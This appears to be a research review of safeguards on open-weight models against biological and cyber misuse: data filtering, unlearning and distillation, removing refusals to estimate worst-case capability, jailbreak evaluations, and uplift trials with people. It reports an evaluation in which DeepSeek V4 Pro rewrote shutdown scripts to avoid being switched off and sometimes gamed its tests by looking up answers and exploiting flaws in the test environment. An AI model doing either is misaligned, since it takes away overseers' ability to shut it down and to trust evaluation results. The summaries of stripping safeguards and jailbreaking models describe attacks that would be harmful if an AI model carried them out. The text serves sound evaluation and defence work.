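*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model's outputs can be a misleading guide to what it has retained. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When both were trained on Korean text, the imitator relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started with random weights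 and was trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model's weights still held Korean after its outputs had stopped showing it, whereas distillation into a model with random weights copies only the outputs.

This suggested a practical method of unlearning first and then distilling. Lee and colleagues applied standard unlearning methods to the bilingual model and trained fresh students on its outputs. The students kept their English and relearned Korean far more slowly than the unlearned model, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never trained on Korean. A parallel experiment that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction gave similar results, though one unlearning method worked less well.

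In the digit experiment of Hinton and colleagues, the student learned to recognize the missing 3s from its teacher's probabilities because the teacher could still recognize them. Unlearning changes the teacher's probabilities before the student trains on them, which explains the different results here. Ordinary distillation includes no unlearning step, so a company can't assume that making a smaller model has removed anything in particular.

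Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage, from 0 (the model is unchanged) to 1 (only noise remains). The damaged copy then trains on the outputs of the undamaged unlearned model until it works properly again. More damage makes the removed ability harder to restore, but the repair takes more computation. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much computation. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

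The results for hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B and tested it on WMDP. The model relearned the removed material more slowly, but its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness. The researchers suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A company that already distils its flagship model could run a much longer repair.

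### How data filtering works

Filtering the training data avoids the need to remove knowledge later. In the most thorough public test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models of the same design from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed in how strictly the researchers had filtered biology relevant to weapons out of that text.

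The filter has two stages. First, a program checks each document against a list of terms and keeps any that contain fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the documents in the main training set. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then reads the rest and removes those it rates as too close to the dangerous topic. The term search takes very little computation, and the second stage keeps harmless biology documents that use the same vocabulary. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

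O'Brien and colleagues also tested a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version, which used both stages in the final phase, removed 5.0% of the documents in that phase.

Before measuring the effect, the researchers had to fix the WMDP-Bio benchmark, because they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, far above chance. Part of the high scores of open-weight models on it may therefore reflect skill at taking tests. The researchers made one version with 868 questions by removing those that other models could answer from the options alone. For another version, with 1,076 questions, they measured how probable the model found each answer on its own, without showing it the options together.

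On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but a rival method called circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. The researchers found no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

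### How well filtering holds up after release

O'Brien and colleagues next trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Training ran for up to 10,000 steps, each of which is one small update to the weights. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout and lasted more than ten times as long as the alternatives. Later training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the knowledge missing from the filtered models. This is useful in itself because many people adapt open-weight models for innocent purposes and then share the results.

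Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the ten thousand steps needed to reverse the safeguard on a model of this size would cost less than $100 in computing. Their estimate assumes that the person already has suitable text, and they note that some people would also lack the technical skill. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder for an amateur but offers little protection against a capable group.

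The experiment supports only the claim that the filtered model acquired dangerous capabilities slowly under the further training the researchers tried, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that other methods would probably work better than theirs. Casper made a stronger claim in a University of Oxford news release, saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which includes tests on the Deep Ignorance models, argues more generally that a model's lack of information does not guarantee that it will resist later training.

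A filtered model can also use dangerous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore make up for some of its missing knowledge. The researchers reply that the model would add little, because a person who can find the text could read it. That is convincing for a single fact in a short abstract, but less so for a model that can explain a difficult paper to a beginner or combine several papers. Adding circuit breaking to filtering reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood every attack in the study.

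The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by mixing invented documents that taught false biology into the final training phase, but found no convincing benefit. Some of these documents raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because exposure to the subject improved the models' guesses.

Filtering seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from few documents, so a model can't easily work them out once those documents are gone. Rudeness and a willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on particular facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.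 It adds that filtering the huge datasets behind general-purpose models can be expensive and prone to errors.

Distillation from a filtered model can also remove hazardous knowledge from a more capable one. Shang and colleagues used a Deep Ignorance model as the teacher for Zephyr-7B, whose training data had included hazardous biology. After on-policy distillation, Zephyr scored 31.3% on the version of WMDP-Bio that hides the options, and 32.0% after later training on mathematics. A copy that had undergone standard unlearning started lower, at 28.1%, but rose to 36.3% after the same training. Distillation made the removal more stable but lowered general ability more, to an average score of 51.4% compared with 56.9% for the unlearned copy. The test used only harmless later training, so it doesn't show how the distilled model would respond to a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge.

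### Newer experiments and the effect of size

O'Brien and colleagues published their study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, and other researchers have since tested finer methods. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Small models have too little knowledge for a useful test of dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving biology. If a long article on another subject contains two sentences of medicine, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can remove just those sentences.

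In one experiment, researchers filtered medical content out of the training data for models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token filtering, and about one thirtieth to match the largest trained with document filtering. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which helps answer the objection that a model must understand a danger in order to refuse to help with it.

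In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as the unwanted topic. They filtered the data and pushed the model away from the topic at intervals during its original training. To match an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much later training on medical text as a model made with filtering alone.

Both kinds of filtering that Rathi and Radford tested had a larger effect on larger models, because unfiltered models improved faster with size than filtered ones. Maiwald and colleagues cite another study that found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. They also found it in specialised protein models, but later training, which took few resources, restored most of what the filter had removed. BioRiskEval, a framework for testing open-weight biological models, led its developers to warn similarly that filtering alone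 may not reliably safeguard such models.

The trend is encouraging, but the published tests only go up to models of about 7 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion. Companies may have run larger tests privately. Anthropic has described an experiment in which it trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. It replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the filtered model might have done worse simply because it had less to learn from.

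### Why commercial models may behave differently

The experimental models differ from commercial ones in more than size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their unfiltered model reached about 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio exam. Corrected for guessing, that means it knew about a third of the answers, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-120b. The knowledge that the filter held back was therefore shallow to begin with. A model that reasons well and knows a lot of permitted biology might work out some of the missing facts, which the experiment could not test. The experimental models also were not trained as assistants and answered one question at a time, whereas a commercial model may search the web and work on a problem for hours. Filtering's weakness when text is supplied to the model would probably matter more there.

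Filtering mistakes also add up in a larger dataset. Suppose a company's training data contains a million hazardous documents and its filter catches 99% of them. Ten thousand remain, and a large model may learn a lot from each. Rathi and Radford found that imperfect labels make filtering less effective, but that a stricter cut-off can compensate by removing more text, including more harmless text. A research team can accept that loss more easily than a company whose customers include biologists.

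The distillation experiments were limited in scale. Their students had at most 14 billion parameters, and training often used only a few thousand examples and in several cases changed only a small fraction of the weights. Commercial distillation can use far more text and is usually accompanied by further safety training, which might repair weakened refusals or hide the damage from simple tests. The experiments are closer to how small open-weight models are made. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student is about the same size as several of the students studied, and anyone who downloads it can repeat the same measurements.

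Distillation could also undermine filtering. Commercial developers often train partly on text from other models, and a filter for dangerous documents would let ordinary answers and lists of numbers through. In the experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, such text still carried traces of the teacher's knowledge. If the same happens with hazardous biology, a developer could filter every human-written document correctly and still reintroduce some of the knowledge through a teacher trained on unfiltered data. Researchers could test this directly by training two students on the same harmless questions, one with answers from a teacher trained on filtered data and the other with answers from a teacher trained on unfiltered data, and comparing their scores on a biology exam.

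## Two different measurements: safeguards under attack and capability without safeguards

Tests of a finished model's potential for misuse measure either how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks or what it can do without safeguards. A model can do well on one measurement and badly on the other. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because whoever downloads one controls its safeguards.

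### Why a low success rate is not a sign of ignorance

Refusals hide a model's knowledge from both attackers and examiners. If attackers get a harmful answer in only 2% of attempts, the model may have an expert's knowledge or almost none.

Refusals can hide a large part of a model's capability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025, on long-form questions about biological threats. Human experts score about 20% on these questions. The public version of the model scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version that OpenAI altered for the study, which no longer refused, scored higher than the experts. The alterations also made the model somewhat better at biology, so only part of the difference was knowledge that the refusals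 had hidden.

A high success rate can also mislead, because a model may comply but give a wrong answer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model, scores answers to a private set of sensitive biology questions on compliance and detail, but not on correctness. A model that gave detailed but useless answers to every question would therefore get the most unsafe score possible. CAISI also found that publicly known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker can get a reply that lacks much of the content.

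Developers can change a model's safeguards without changing its capability. According to Baptista and Chen, Anthropic's Mythos is its Claude Fable 5 model with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, so the two models have the same underlying ability but differ in what they will do for a user.

Jailbreak tests of an open-weight model give only a lower bound on how easily people can misuse it, as CAISI notes about its own results for GLM-5.2.

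### A worked example

Take a hosted model with high capability. If it answered every question, it would raise a novice's chance of completing a difficult laboratory project by 20 percentage points, but its safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests. An open-weight model has only moderate capability, but people can strip its safeguards, after which it answers everything. If the help a person gets is proportional to the share of requests the model answers, then

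$$U = p \times u$$

where $p$ is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, $u$ is the uplift it would give with no safeguards, and $U$ is the uplift the person actually gets. For the hosted model, $U$ is 0.05 × 20, or 1 percentage point. For the open-weight model, $p$ is 1, so $U$ is simply the uplift that moderate capability provides. All the numbers here are invented.

| Model | Uplift with no safeguards | Share of harmful requests answered | Actual uplift |
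|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, high capability | 20 points | 5% | 1 point |
| Open-weight, if moderate capability is enough to help | 8 points | 100% | 8 points |
| Open-weight, if moderate capability is not enough | 0.2 points | 100% | 0.2 points |

The weaker model is eight times as dangerous as the stronger one in the second row, but a fifth as dangerous in the third. Its safeguards are equally poor in both rows, and its exam score could be the same too. Which model is more dangerous depends on whether the weaker model's uplift is above or below 1 point, and no jailbreak test can measure that.

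Moderate capability could help very little if the project has many steps that depend on one another. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get all 20 steps right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), compared with about 0.3% for a model that is right 75% of the time. Someone who can spot and correct mistakes loses much less, but a novice would struggle to do that. If the novice lacks only a few facts, though, and the moderate model can supply them, it might provide nearly the full 20 points, and the hosted model's extra ability would hardly matter.

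The formula also treats 95% as a fixed property of the hosted model, but the effect of that block rate depends on what the provider does after blocking a request. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a user who can keep trying has a better than even chance of getting at least one answer within 14 attempts. If the provider closes the account at the fifth blocked request, that user gets about 0.26 answers on average (5 × 0.05/0.95). In practice, attempts are not independent, because a jailbreak that works on one request may work on many others. An average success rate of 5% can therefore mean that a few people get nearly everything they ask for and most get nothing.

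A provider that discovers such a jailbreak can repair its filters, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies people have already downloaded. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of such options as permanent. People can also train an open-weight model further, so its capabilities can change after release.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

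OpenAI tried to measure that possibility before it published gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker would not use the released version unmodified, so they made the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b they could and tested those. The study appears to be the first full test of unconstrained capability that a developer ran before releasing a model's weights.

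The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who can alter an existing model but cannot build one of the same quality from scratch. The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks a model's ability to improve AI systems, but the researchers left that out because gpt-oss was far below the High threshold for it.

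The refusals could be removed with little or no loss of general ability, so the built-in safeguards of gpt-oss could not count for much in the decision.

The researchers compared their altered model with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below High in both fields. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might extract from a hosted model. They also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models, namely DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. These were the results on OpenAI's four biology tests:

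| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form threat questions | Lower | Too close to all three to separate |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Higher by more than chance would explain |

Even the altered model was well below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. These results are more concerning than those from OpenAI's own tests, where the model trailed o3, because matching o3 puts it closer to the High threshold.

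In cybersecurity, the alterations made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as time management and tool use, which extra work on cybersecurity did not fix. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals also revealed no hidden ability.

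The comparison with other open-weight models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. OpenAI tried to make its own model as capable as possible but tested the others as published, and the same treatment might have improved them too. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out their own model's full capability, and that some margins of error were several points wide. It is harder to tell whether they understated the model's absolute danger than whether it stood out from its rivals. They also studied only the larger model, although the smaller gpt-oss-20b is easier to run privately.

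One of their results bears on data filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. It had not done this halving for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology, so the halving had no substantial effect. This does not contradict the Deep Ignorance experiments, because O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the relevant documents, and a model can still learn most of a subject from half the text about it.

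In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, dated 5 August 2025, OpenAI says the study's results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss, a decision it could not reverse. The researchers judged that the model might add a little to the biological capability available to the public but would not significantly advance it, because another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released version on most tests. They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone. If each new open-weight model is only slightly better than the last, a series of releases could reach the High or Critical level without any one of them looking like a large step.

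The Chinese models in the study now have more capable successors, and OpenAI's o3 is several generations old. OpenAI has since rated even its cheap GPT-5.6 Luna model High for biology. If a developer showed today that a new open-weight model only matched its open rivals, those rivals would be much stronger than the ones OpenAI used. The result would support a claim of low marginal risk, but it wouldn't show that the model falls below High. Wallace and colleagues foresaw this, writing that even small open models might reach High if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace.

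### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, first evaluated DeepSeek's open-weight models in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they trailed US models in performance, cost and security. The cost disadvantage had disappeared by April 2026, when CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

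V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI compares models by using item response theory to combine results from many benchmarks into one ability score. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of completing a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of completing, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

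DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro much closer to the frontier than CAISI does, about level with models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, so a model could not do well on those by having seen the questions. CAISI's estimate of the lag is also longer than Epoch AI's four months, but CAISI compares Chinese models with US ones, while Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones and uses different tests.

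The gap between models also varies by subject, which an average lag doesn't show. On a test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On FrontierScience, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, they scored 74% and 79%, and V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6. The scientific gap may look small partly because strong models all do well on such tests. Still, for someone concerned about biology, an eight-month lag overall doesn't necessarily mean an eight-month lag in scientific knowledge, and none of the tests measured hazardous biology.

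CAISI tested biology safeguards when it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, roughly equal to GPT-5.2 from six months before. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often, and in more detail, than the US models. In cybersecurity, it refused most of the openly malicious questions but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. Its refusals seemed to depend on how plainly a request stated a bad purpose.

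When CAISI measured safeguards, it tested the US models with their companies' service safeguards on, as customers would use them. It ran the Chinese models on its own computers with only their built-in safeguards, as someone who had downloaded them would. The comparison therefore shows what users of each kind of model would encounter, but not which company trained its model to refuse more reliably. A hosted version of GLM-5.2 with its own filters might have blocked more.

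When CAISI measured capability, it switched off the US models' service safeguards but left every model's built-in safeguards in place. This comes close to testing unconstrained capability on ordinary science questions, because models rarely refuse them. It is a weaker test than OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, because CAISI did not test what the model could do after someone altered it. GLM-5.2's results therefore combine a safeguard test in biology with capability tests in other subjects, and do not measure its ability to help with hazardous biology.

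For Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, testers did measure capability and safeguards in the same field. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how far models got in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 was therefore weaker than the best US models and poorly protected, like the open-weight model in the worked example.

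K3 nevertheless completed the whole attack once in ten tries, while the strongest models did so six or seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and provides the initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not extend to well-protected companies. On a separate benchmark for building attacks on browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in in 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in an average of 20. K3's moderate capability was enough only for the easier target, so the answer to the question in the worked example can change with the task.

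It can also change within weeks. On that browser benchmark, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the institutes' tests in July. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Baptista and Chen noted. Differences in set-up could account for some of the increase from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3 too, according to NIST.

The security firm Mindgard described getting two Kimi models to explain how to make biological weapons, according to a September 2026 BBC report carried in Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026). This is evidence of weak safeguards, but it does not establish that the explanations would work.

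### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) is the most complete published attempt to measure both properties in one Chinese open-weight model. Concordia is an AI safety consultancy in Beijing. The assessment covers the August version of V4 Pro, which is newer than the one CAISI evaluated.

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. The two companies agreed the payment in advance, so it did not depend on the findings, which DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block. These terms remove the most direct pressure on an evaluator, though a consultancy may still hope for more work from the same client. DeepSeek did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

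Concordia ran black-box tests, sending requests to the model through an interface and studying the replies without examining or altering the weights. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Concordia tested the model with and without added guardrails, which correspond to service safeguards. It compared the model with the April version of V4 Pro, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

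In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed model and the best open-weight model. Concordia's main concerns about misuse were cyberattacks and biology. It found that the model can help people find and exploit software flaws but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target alone. In biology, the model beat human scores on some benchmarks, and Concordia thinks it may reduce the knowledge needed for certain tasks with both harmless and harmful uses, such as working out why a laboratory experiment failed. The model showed considerable knowledge of chemistry but did not rank first in the comparison.

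V4 Pro can therefore rank below the best models and still beat human scores on some exams. The ranking is relevant to its marginal risk, but the comparison with human scores is better evidence of whether it could help a novice.

In normal use, the safeguards were much better than those of the April version. But when Concordia tested them with adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's replies, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area.

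Guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points under attack, with the largest gain in biology. V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with guardrails on, but it broke safety rules far more often without them. A private copy can therefore lack much of the protection against biological misuse that Concordia measured, and a customer's protection may vary between hosting companies.

FAR.AI, a US research group, also found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas in an earlier stress test that Stan cites. DeepSeek paid Concordia but did not commission it to reach a particular verdict, and FAR.AI came to a similar one, so the payment is a poor reason to dismiss the finding about robustness.

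Concordia is more cautious about some of its other results. V4 Pro often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, especially in two benchmarks of how it behaves when someone threatens to shut it down or gives it a motive to act against its users. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. If a model acts differently when it detects a test, such percentages may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, had the same difficulty in its unpaid October tests of V4.1 Flash, a newer DeepSeek model.

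This problem affects knowledge tests less. A model that recognises an exam cannot answer a virology question it doesn't know, but it could withhold an answer it does know. Concordia checked its records for refusals that might have lowered capability scores. It also found that the model sometimes looked for the answers directly or exploited flaws in the test environment, which would raise its scores. Shortcuts of exactly this kind were rare, so they probably did not change the overall ranking.

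The assessment's larger limitation is its black-box design. Concordia tested V4 Pro as DeepSeek published it, whereas OpenAI tested gpt-oss after trying to make it as dangerous as possible. Altering gpt-oss raised its biology scores substantially, mainly by removing refusals and improving its use of the web. Similar changes may raise V4 Pro's scores less, because Concordia watched for refusals in its capability tests, but those scores are still better read as a minimum than as a worst case.

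Concordia warns that lower dangerous capability does not necessarily mean lower risk in use. In the worked example, its findings suggest a high $p$ for a private copy of V4 Pro, since the safeguards fail under attack and the owner can remove them. The findings also place $u$ below that of the strongest models, but they do not give it a value, which would require a trial with people.

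## Trials with people: how much a model helps someone without expertise

An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model, whereas exams and safeguard tests measure what the model does. Some participants work with a model, others work without one, and the researchers compare the results. These trials give the most direct estimate of $u$ in the worked example, the help that a model provides when no safeguard limits it. But they are slow and expensive, and nearly all have used the strongest models of their time.

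### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people and assign them to groups at random. If participants chose their own group, those who picked the model might already be more motivated or better with computers, and the comparison would partly measure those differences. With random assignment, such differences between the groups arise only by chance, and they tend to shrink as the groups get larger.

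One group gets the internet and a model, and the control group gets only the internet. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so researchers have to block these for the control group. They also choose the outcome in advance, such as a finished laboratory product, an exam score or an expert's rating of a written plan, so that they can't try many measures and report the most striking one. Ideally, whoever marks the work doesn't know which group produced it.

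Researchers can express the same result in several ways. If a share $p_1$ of people succeed with the model and $p_0$ without it, then

$$\text{difference} = p_1 - p_0, \qquad \text{risk ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

If a model raises the success rate from 5% to 18%, the difference is 13 percentage points, the risk ratio is 3.6 and the odds ratio is about 4.2. People often describe both ratios as "times as likely", although the odds ratio is larger whenever the model helps.

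A trial's result also depends on whether the model's safeguards were on. If they were, a finding of no uplift may mean only that the model refused to help. A trial with safeguards off comes closer to showing what someone could get from a private copy of an open-weight model.

### The largest laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in synthetic biology, ran the largest laboratory trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They did have some background in science, since about four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields.

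They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. The 77 people in the model group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with the safety classifiers (automated filters) switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks, namely growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. These are the results, mostly from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

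| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The models did not raise the completion rate for the core tasks, which surprised many experts. In a survey before the results, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

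The results on separate tasks look slightly better for the models. The gap in growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was significant, with 79.7% of those using models succeeding, compared with 62.5% of those without. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because people chose whether to keep attending after they had been randomly assigned, and the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

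### Why an interval that includes 1 does not prove there was no effect

Four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. With two more successes, the model group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% against 6.6%. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models more than doubling it.

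Hong and colleagues later pooled the five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that model access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the assumptions of the analysis hold, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). Because the researchers designed this analysis after seeing the results, it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered beforehand.

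A ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference. The interval includes 1, so the trial does not establish whether they helped. If 12% of people can complete a task with the internet alone, as with producing the virus, a ratio of 0.74 would lower that to 9%, 1.42 would raise it to 17%, and 2.62 would raise it to 31%. The results are too uncertain to distinguish these cases with confidence, although the last would be alarming. The same analysis gave an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1.

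The trial was also too small to reliably detect a difference in such rare successes. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 12% to 17% would take about 770 people in each group, ten times as many as Active Site had. The trial is still fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not multiply a novice's chance of success at such tasks by much more than 2.6.

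### Clumsy hands or bad advice

A newer, better model could help much more if these ones helped so little because they gave bad advice, but it might make little difference if the novices mainly lacked manual skill.

Some of the evidence suggests that a lack of hands-on skill limited participants. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video shows how to hold and move things. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

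*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, reanalyzes the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It looks at a planning step in the DNA task, done entirely on a computer, in which people choose the right materials from a list. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but many had ordered a mix of right and wrong items and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied.

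If all 60 people who ordered any materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The real figure would probably be lower, since people who found the right materials despite poor advice may have been better at lab work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from a repeat of the trial, though nobody has published one yet.

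Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for protection. The Active Site results partly support them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the designers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five people in either group completed each of the other two core tasks, even in a fully equipped laboratory.

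An earlier and much smaller trial was also inconclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three succeeded with the model and one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it.

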